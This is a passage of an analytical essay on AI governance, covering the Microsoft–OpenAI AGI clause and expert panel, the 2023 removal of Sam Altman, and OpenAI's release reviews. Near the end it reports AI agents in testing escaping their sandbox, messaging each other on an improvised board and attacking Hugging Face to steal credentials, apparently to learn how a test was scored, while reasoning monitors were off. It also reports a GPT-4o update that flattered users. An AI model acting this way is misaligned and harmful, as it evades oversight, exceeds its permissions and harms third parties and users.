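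LeCun's examples suggest a better test. He says any ten-year-old can learn to clear a dinner table in one attempt. Researchers could take two identical robots, one controlled by a JEPA system and the other by a system built on a language model, give both the same few demonstrations, and have each clear a table in an unfamiliar kitchen. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a language model. Muse Wonder already accepts images and learns partly by reinforcement, or trial and error with rewards. If a successor cleared the table, LeCun could say it was no longer a text predictor, while Dubois would call it another gradual step.

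Zuckerberg could have funded both programmes without knowing which was right. AMI's first $1.03 billion is less than three days of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026. Meta was in effect funding both while LeCun worked there, and it lost much of that hedge when he left. Giving him a separate budget and a reporting line that did not run through Wang would have cost little compared with Meta's capital spending, though he might have left anyway.

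## The Microsoft and OpenAI contract: who may declare artificial general intelligence

Zuckerberg could choose a research programme without proving LeCun wrong. OpenAI and Microsoft created a harder problem in 2019, when they agreed that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would stop at artificial general intelligence (AGI). Someone would have to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and billions of dollars depended on that decision. Over the next seven years, the companies changed who would decide and what would count as proof. In April 2026, they stopped making payments depend on the decision.

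### "Pre-AGI" technology

OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, defines AGI in its April 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In July 2019 it said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft invested $1 billion and provided computing infrastructure, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*.

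The 36-page contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* shows that the contract uses the charter's definition of AGI, changed to the singular. The companies thus made a commercial licence depend on a sentence from a mission statement.

OpenAI's board had the power to declare that the company had attained artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Microsoft had no veto. Fortune (2024) quoted OpenAI's description of its own structure, which said that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and that Microsoft's licences did not cover such a system. If experts had split, the board could have sided with the group it found more convincing or the one whose view better suited its interests, and Microsoft would probably have had to go to court to challenge the decision.

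*OpenAI has an AGI problem* points out that OpenAI stood to regain control of its intellectual property by announcing AGI as early as possible, while Microsoft stood to gain by delaying the announcement. But negotiators have little reason to draft a clause carefully when neither side expects to use it. The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the AGI clause in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

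Microsoft's exposure then grew. At the trial in May 2026, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the decision to invest in OpenAI a "one-way door". GeekWire reported that Microsoft could not afford separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it diverted computing power from its own AI teams and, in Nadella's words, took "a massive dependency on OpenAI". A decision by OpenAI's board about the disputed term "artificial general intelligence" could now cut Microsoft off from technology its own products relied on.

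### A $100 billion test

In 2023 the companies added a second condition, according to documents that The Information described in December 2024 and Willison quotes. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the old definition of AGI, so a system would have to outperform people at most valuable work and also be able to earn the money. Many people took it as a new definition instead.

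The profit test protected Microsoft by making an early declaration much harder to defend, since OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. OpenAI gave up most of its leverage, though it could still argue, before a system had earned anything, that the system was able to earn $100 billion. A split among AI researchers would have mattered less than before, because even a unanimous finding that AI outperformed people would not have been enough to justify a declaration. The argument would have shifted to revenue forecasters, who also disagree with one another.

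The threshold may not have been a fixed number either. GeekWire reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. According to a footnote, the figure would grow by 20% a year from 2025, roughly doubling in four years. If the profit test followed the investors' entitlements, OpenAI's target would have risen at the same rate. In the 2025 restructuring, the companies removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, so the test no longer had a "maximum" to refer to unless they rewrote it.

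### A panel with no published members

On 28 October 2025 the companies announced new terms. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that it would have lost as much as $10 billion if it had not done so by the end of the year. Microsoft received a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, worth around $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

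This gave the panel a veto. It could refuse to confirm a declaration, but on the published terms it could not make one, and neither could Microsoft. The announcement by OpenAI (2025) also made the answer less important to Microsoft than it had been. Verification would end three things:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including its position as the only cloud provider for OpenAI's programming interface.
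- Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise run through 2030.
- Its share of OpenAI's revenue, although OpenAI could spread the payments over a longer period.

Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. A declaration of AGI by OpenAI would even benefit Microsoft, by lifting the limits on computing power that applied if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to build AGI itself.

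The companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel or how they would choose its members, as *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* noted on the day. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* reported that they gave no clear definition of AGI and no criteria. They also published no voting rule and no standard of proof, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI would have to show that AGI was more likely than not or beyond serious doubt.

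These omissions would have mattered if the panel had disagreed. If three of five members had accepted a declaration, OpenAI would have won under majority voting but lost under a unanimity rule. A deadlock would have favoured Microsoft, because OpenAI would have kept sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI.

The choice of members could have decided the outcome before they saw any evidence. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic and Microsoft Researchers Weigh Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that at a panel discussion at Harvard in September 2026, Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, put the probability of AGI at zero, while Jackson Kernion of Anthropic disagreed with him about the limits of AI. Neither man would count as independent, but a professor with Archer's view would almost always vote against finding that AGI had been reached, and whoever appointed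 her could know that in advance.

AI companies already accept more open arrangements when less money is at stake. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, named the academics on its verification panel and published their duties, which include overseeing how it tests models on hidden puzzles. Their task is easier because ARC Prize had already written the puzzles and set the scoring rules.

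### Two months from "unchanged" to "independent"

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, whose cloud business competes with Microsoft's. In a joint statement the same day, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the terms of their own partnership had not changed, including the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI would therefore still declare AGI and the panel would still verify the declaration, with the same interests on each side and the same uncertainty about a split. The statement did not give the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether it still included the profit test after the removal of the caps.

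The companies amended the agreement two months later. Under the terms published by OpenAI (2026) on 27 April, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft stops paying a revenue share to OpenAI. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider.

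The percentage stayed at 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and GeekWire cites a report that the cap is $38 billion. If both figures are right and the share applies to all of OpenAI's revenue, the payments stop once that revenue totals $190 billion, even if that is before 2030.

These payments do not depend on whether OpenAI has built AGI, so disagreement among experts does not affect them. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) read the amendment the same way. Both were interpreting the phrase about technology progress, since OpenAI's announcement mentioned neither AGI nor the panel. The announcement also left out Microsoft's access to research methods, which had been due to end when AGI was verified or in 2030. The panel, if the companies ever appoint it, may still have to verify AGI to settle when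 that access ends.

Commercial pressure probably did more to end the clause than any new thinking about AGI. OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud providers, and waiting for a panel to verify AGI was an impractical way to get permission. Directions on Microsoft reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and that Microsoft hinted at disputing the deal but took no legal action.

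### What a panel cannot decide

Suppose the companies had appointed three excellent panellists, who were given the charter's definition and agreed on every measurement. Office work accounts for 60% of all wages and physical work for 40%. AI outperforms the average worker at 80% of the office work, measured by pay, and at none of the physical work.

The first panellist multiplies 60% by 80% and gets 48% of economically valuable work, which is less than "most", so she votes no. The second thinks the definition was meant to cover only work that software can do, so he gets 80% and votes yes. The third also leaves out physical work, but she thinks "outperform humans" means outperforming good professionals rather than average ones. AI does that for only 35% of office work, so she votes no.

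The experts disagree about what "artificial general intelligence" means, so another year of testing would not settle the dispute. Their knowledge of machine learning gives them no special authority on that question. If they decide it by a vote, they are adding a term that the companies left out of the contract, and the losing company can fairly object that it never agreed to it.

The companies could have written a stricter definition with numerical thresholds, like those in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys. A panel could have tested a system against those thresholds, with some dispute over borderline cases. But each company could also have estimated when OpenAI would meet them, so agreeing on the wording would have meant agreeing on roughly who would get the money. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that Altman and Nadella showed in a joint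 podcast that they shared neither a definition nor a timeline. The companies left the question to unnamed experts, which let them sign in October without resolving it.

A court would have had the same difficulty. In the Musk trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail, as The Information reports in *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom*. She could do that because Musk alleged a breach of charitable trust. In a lawsuit over whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, the definition of AGI would have been the main issue.

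A date is easier to agree on because the two sides can accept it for opposite reasons, without revealing what they expect to happen. Under the October terms, revenue sharing would have continued until the panel verified AGI. Counting from the start of 2026, that would have been three years if verification came at the end of 2028 and 24 years if it came at the end of 2049. The April terms require up to five years in either case. On the payments alone, OpenAI gains from the change if AGI comes late or the panel deadlocks, and Microsoft gains if AGI comes soon and the panel verifies it promptly.

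Other companies can often find a measurement that serves the same purpose. The electricity company could charge its data-centre customers by the megawatt-hour, which a meter records, rather than promise them new prices when AI becomes "transformative".

### The public's side of the bargain

The fixed date suits the two companies, but the clause also had a public purpose. OpenAI's charter promises that AGI will benefit all of humanity, and keeping AGI out of Microsoft's licence was one of the few contractual terms that gave that promise any force. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI building a benign superintelligence, paying its investors their capped return and ending the relationship. The investors would have no legal recourse because they had agreed to those terms. Under the April terms, if OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft keeps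 its licence for another four years. The public was supposed to benefit from the exclusion but had no part in the negotiations that replaced it with a fixed date.

On this view, vagueness can even be useful. A company can train a system to pass a precise test, or hold it just short of the threshold. A neutral judge with a general standard can instead look at what the system does. Courts apply phrases such as "reasonable care" to machines that nobody had imagined when those phrases came into use.

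That is a good argument for a different panel from the one the companies announced. Judges follow precedents, give their reasons in public and can order people to produce evidence. The parties also do not pick them. OpenAI and Microsoft promised independence but published nothing that would secure it. Only OpenAI could bring a question to the panel, so the panel could do nothing for the public if OpenAI chose to stay silent, perhaps to avoid unsettling investors. A panel with a public mission would need the power to open an inquiry itself, access to unreleased models, and members whom neither company could choose or remove.

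It would also need a more specific question than whether a system is AGI. If the worry is that one company will control systems that can replace most workers or run a cyberattack unaided, the contract can list those abilities and specify what happens when a system has them. The October terms instead let Microsoft use models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". That phrase is at least as open to dispute as "AGI", and the companies did not say who would judge what was appropriate.

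A contract can also combine a judge's decision with a fixed date. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that Microsoft's rights to the research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. An early finding could still have ended those rights sooner, but a divided panel could have prolonged them only until the end of 2030.

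## OpenAI's board in November 2023

The 2019 contract with Microsoft let OpenAI's directors decide when the company had reached AGI. On 17 November 2023, the directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. He was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. Former directors and executives have since testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, and most of their testimony about the removal concerns whether the board could believe what Altman told it. Many people had instead seen the removal as a fight between experts who wanted to slow AI down and executives who wanted to speed it up.

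### A board without shareholders

When OpenAI restructured in 2019 to take investors' money, the original non-profit's directors kept control of the whole organization. Their duty was to the non-profit's mission of benefiting humanity, and investors could not vote them out. The independent directors also held no shares in the company, as OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced Altman's removal.

| Director | Position | Technical background |
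|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Start-up investor and manager, not an AI researcher |
| Greg Brockman | Chairman and president | Software engineer |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Leading researcher on neural networks |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Ran a software company with its own AI product, Poe |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | AI educator |
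| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | AI policy specialist with degrees in chemical engineering and security studies |

Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner voted to remove Altman. Only Sutskever worked at OpenAI, so the other three depended on management for most of what they knew. McCauley testified that she had thought OpenAI's structure could resist investor pressure, but that it needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Sutskever recalled seeing her at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met.

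### Five days

The directors announced on Friday 17 November that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and said they expected a seamless transition. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, according to Sutskever's sworn testimony of October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Sutskever also said that the directors spent part of that weekend discussing a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it and recalled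 the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Murati spent her two days as interim chief executive trying to bring Altman back, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On 19 November the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the company that became the video-streaming service Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

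Microsoft then announced it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group. The New Civil Rights Movement reported that about 91% of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. On 21 November the directors gave in. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, became chair of a new board with Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI but had no board seat, gained a non-voting observer.

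The letter is weak evidence that the staff thought Altman honest. Sutskever, who had written the case against Altman, also signed it. He testified that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

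### What the directors said they had not been told

Toner first gave detailed examples in a May 2024 podcast interview, quoted in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes.

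Toner's best-known example was ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. She testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed, according to Lopatto's notes from court. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, supported her on this point, testifying that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis is hardly a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

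Taylor and Summers replied to Toner in *The Economist*. According to Business Insider, they wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that was already available, and that in six months they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". The first point explains why an executive might not have thought to tell the board about the launch. The second concerns how Altman treated a different board, after the old one had tried to dismiss him for withholding information.

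The most serious examples concern the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with Microsoft that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo, to skip this review. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department, had given her a different account, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that an early deployment of GPT-4 in India was another warning sign for the directors.

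Altman told the jury that he disagreed with the testimony portraying him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said.

Even a completed review would have given the directors limited assurance. Toner compared building AI models to alchemy rather than chemistry, meaning that nobody had a clear-cut way to test whether they were safe. She said the Deployment Safety Board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. But a director who cannot find out whether a review took place lacks even that limited assurance.

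### The 52-page memo

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the vote. He testified that he was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened when several directors left in quick succession. The independent directors then asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He used a disappearing email because he feared leaks. He did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions about removing him "disappear".

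Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer went through the memo with Sutskever and asked how he had checked it. The memo said that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it, or Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the Deployment Safety Board. When the lawyer asked whether Altman had supported or opposed that review, Sutskever answered, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." The memo suggested people the directors might interview, but Sutskever did not remember the directors discussing whether to do so.

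The memo may still be accurate. Murati repeated its claim about the safety review under oath, and her account of Altman telling different people opposite things matches Sutskever's own experience. But for several of the memo's main claims, the directors relied on one witness, through an intermediary. Their agreement with one another added little evidence, as Goldman argues about experts who follow a common source. Calling Kwon, a lawyer, to ask whether he had cleared a model would have added much more, and would have required no knowledge of neural networks.

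The directors also misjudged Murati, their main witness. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", Reuters reported. Murati testified that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the board for a fuller justification. Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, thinks her documents mostly make her own story more confusing. Her position may be consistent, since an executive can complain about her boss and still think dismissing him would wreck the company. But the directors' plan depended on her willingness to replace him, and she began working for his return almost immediately.

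Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. That gave him a reason to soften his criticism of Altman, which makes his continued support for the memo's accusations more credible. His other main criticism, that the board rushed the process because it was inexperienced, suited OpenAI's defence and so calls for more caution, though an outside review had reached a similar conclusion.

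### The WilmerHale review

The new board set up a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the old board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down. They also found that the directors had not acted out of worry about safety, security, the speed of development, the company's finances or what it had told investors and customers.

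WilmerHale also criticised the directors for acting hastily, without notice to important stakeholders, a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to answer their concerns. The directors' own announcement had described "a deliberative review process". WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

Those two conclusions are compatible, because a board can dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts without proving misconduct. Neither establishes whether Altman lied. A "breakdown in trust" means that the directors stopped believing him, rightly or wrongly. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the committee that commissioned it belonged to the board that had replaced the one under examination. Still, Taylor told journalists that the review found his predecessors had acted in good faith (Daily Journal).

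Elon Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman because the jury found that he had sued too late (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, May 2026). The jury therefore did not need to decide whether Altman had misled his directors, which left that question still unsettled.

### Caution against speed

Some evidence supports the common reading of Altman's removal. Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever had warned that Altman was not paying attention to the risks of AI. McCauley testified that she doubted the board's oversight at a time when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". In October 2023 Toner published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic's. The merger talks and Toner's remark about the mission suggest that at least some directors would rather have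 lost the company than left it under leaders they distrusted.

But if the directors had split over speed, they should have disagreed about some decision that affected it, and neither the board's announcement nor the WilmerHale summary identifies one. The memo's first accusation was about lying and management. Toner testified that the directors acted because of a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single cause. They chose Murati to replace him. She had led the development of ChatGPT and already ran the company's product work, so she would have been an odd choice for a board trying to slow the company down.

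The two sides also did not divide according to their views on safety. Sutskever thought Toner's paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and at one point he supported asking her to leave the board, but weeks later they both voted to remove Altman. He also opposed the merger with Anthropic, a company whose founders had made safety their main selling point. D'Angelo, who also voted for the removal, was selling AI products himself and stayed on the board to work with Altman.

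Many of the directors' examples involved safety reviews, but WilmerHale said safety was not the cause. The two accounts can both be true if the directors needed accurate information for safety reasons but acted because they distrusted Altman. A director who thought GPT-4 Turbo harmless would still need to know whether anyone had reviewed it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, made a similar argument. He testified that if Altman had released the model without a review and lied about it, as Musk's side alleged, the board could not accept that even if the model turned out to be safe.

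The outcome affected safety work, whatever its cause. Campbell thought the new directors had less safety experience than the old ones. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded the two teams working on long-term risks, though Campbell did not claim that the new board ordered this.

### Why legal authority was not enough

Nobody disputed that the four directors could dismiss Altman. Unlike Zuckerberg at Meta, Altman could not vote the directors out, and he lost his job as soon as they voted. But OpenAI could not run without its staff of about 770, who could resign, and the computing power that Microsoft supplied. About 700 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made the threat credible because they could continue similar work together under Altman. Engineers whom a company cannot replace can block its decisions, even if no document gives them that power.

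Sutskever testified that he did not think the staff would "feel strongly either way", and WilmerHale found that the old board had not anticipated that its decision would destabilise the company. The three part-time directors heard about the staff mainly from management, so they could easily misjudge them. But Sutskever worked with the staff every day and misjudged them too, so more visits to the office might not have helped the other directors.

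The directors might have kept more support if they had explained themselves. Murati and Shear both asked for reasons or evidence while running the company. Microsoft's Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candour and called the directors' handling "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Employees therefore had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details. McCauley said the board had meanwhile received reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

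The directors' lack of evidence made it harder for them to explain why they had fired Altman. Publishing the memo would have exposed Murati as its main source, and Kwon, Lightcap and others could have contradicted passages that nobody had checked with them. Sutskever testified that speaking to the people named in the memo "didn't occur to me". He had deliberately kept the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would stop the discussions. The fear was reasonable, since Altman had many allies, but the directors then had to defend the accusations without having heard his answers.

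The directors could have hired a law firm before the vote instead of leaving their successors to do it afterwards. Lawyers acting for the independent directors could have started with a narrow question, such as how OpenAI had decided which models needed a safety review, and interviewed Kwon and Murati. The inquiry might have leaked, but it might also have cleared Altman of some accusations or given the directors findings to show Microsoft and the staff. WilmerHale, the firm their successors hired, took about three months, and no evidence made public so far points to an emergency in November 2023 that could not have waited that long.

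A board can reduce its need for secrecy by setting up its own sources of information before it distrusts anyone. If directors routinely meet the head of safety and the general counsel without the chief executive, another such meeting won't cause alarm. In March 2024 OpenAI's new board announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline and additional board committees, and it later added a Safety and Security Committee to oversee releases. A hotline might have let someone complain to the directors about GPT-4 Turbo without going through Sutskever, though the directors would still have had to call Kwon.

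## OpenAI's release decisions, 2025 to 2026

In 2023 OpenAI's directors could not tell whether anyone had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo before its release. The company has since written down who reviews a new model and given a board committee authority to stop a release. These rules matter most when the evidence is mixed, as it was for an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and for a much more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026.

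### From test results to the board

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company makes release decisions. It covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three AI abilities that could cause such harms: biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and research that improves AI itself.

Each ability has a High and a Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many of the best-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI can release it. A Critical model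 needs such safeguards during development as well.

OpenAI staff first run automated tests that indicate whether a model may have reached a threshold. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, which can ask for deeper study or outside opinions. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. He or his delegate also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without consulting the group, so the group cannot "filibuster" a decision.

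The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees management's release decisions. Altman left the committee in 2024, and OpenAI made it independent that September. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named four members. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, is the chair. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to remove Altman in 2023, Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of US Cyber Command, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Management briefs the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and the committee can delay a release until its concerns are addressed. It also meets regularly with OpenAI's safety and security staff, a source of information that the directors of 2023 mostly lacked.

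For more than a year, outsiders did not know whether the committee had ever used this power. Kolter declined to say in an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) because the committee's proceedings are confidential. At the Musk trial in May 2026, he testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay", that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers and campaigners critical of OpenAI, quotes this testimony as an encouraging sign but points out that the public still does not know when or why the committee acted. A week's delay to a minor model would be much weaker evidence of the committee's strength than a month's delay to a flagship.

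### What California and Delaware added

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose with shareholders' interests. The original non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, reviewed the plan and agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI.

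Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when a model is below the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all the board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

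Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. They also make those powers harder to take away, because OpenAI must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court would hear disputes over the California agreement. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar duty to give notice of significant governance changes.

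It is unclear whether the committee must approve a release or may only review it. Under California's agreement, the committee is to have an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, through a contract between the non-profit and the company. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, however, the committee "can review decisions" and the board may reverse them. If the committee's approval is not required, a model goes out unless somebody objects in time. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security". According to Not For Private Gain, it had also not updated the framework to reflect the agreements as of September 2026.

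The coalition found that every non-profit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. These directors had to protect the mission from commercial pressure while also looking after the business as company directors. California responded with annual training on the two sets of duties. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, had its own staff.

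In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021. He then founded a research organisation in the same field and became an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

According to a footnote to the announcement, Christiano will recuse himself "as a Senior Technical Advisor" from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. That is his government title, so the recusal appears to restrict his work for the government and not his work on the committee, where it would leave him almost nothing to do. The committee therefore gains a specialist who can question test results in detail, but he will no longer help the government evaluate any company's models.

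His appointment also helps OpenAI meet a deadline. Delaware required at least two directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year, and Kolter and Christiano make two. But California asks for at least one "current" non-profit director besides the chair to serve only on the non-profit's board. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed, so on a strict reading someone else would still have to leave the company's board.

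### GPT-4o: a feeling against the numbers

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. According to the account the company published a week later, the update had done well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, so the testers had no score to support their view. The company released the update because users had responded well. It then found that the new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

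The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. People often enjoy flattery, so a test of what they like tends to miss it. OpenAI had also used ratings from ChatGPT users to train the update, so the test shared a bias with the training it was supposed to check. Only the expert testers were likely to catch this mistake. A decision-maker who counted the favourable results would have given the testers too little weight, for the reason Goldman gives about experts who all follow one source.

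A company need not stop every release that makes a tester uneasy. If testers are uneasy about half of all updates, and most of those updates turn out fine, their unease is weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI could check how well such warnings predict problems by recording them before each launch and comparing them with what users later report. It could also have asked the testers for examples and spent a few days turning them into a test, since the personality change was not urgent.

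OpenAI did not say who made the decision, and whether the committee took part is undocumented. The *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI had revised ten days earlier, applies to updates that could plausibly reach a dangerous capability, so a more flattering chatbot probably fell outside it. Kolter describes the committee's remit as broader, including effects on users' mental health. OpenAI later promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests looked good.

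### A breach before any release

The worst failure of OpenAI's safeguards in this period happened during testing. Not For Private Gain reconstructs it from the company's disclosures and press reports. In spring 2026, models in training found a way out of their sandbox to the internet. From 12 May, AI agents meant to work separately exchanged messages on an improvised board. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed cybersecurity tests three days later.

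About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They took more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only a week later, after Hugging Face had made the attack public. METR, which investigated, concluded in August that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' written reasoning had not been running on these tests. California later sued the company over the breach.

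Nobody had proposed releasing these agents, so the committee had no launch to delay. The employees running the tests made the important decisions, such as whether to continue after 27 June. The public does not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, but by then the attack was over. A committee that wants to prevent such incidents needs to hear about unexplained behaviour while a test is still running.

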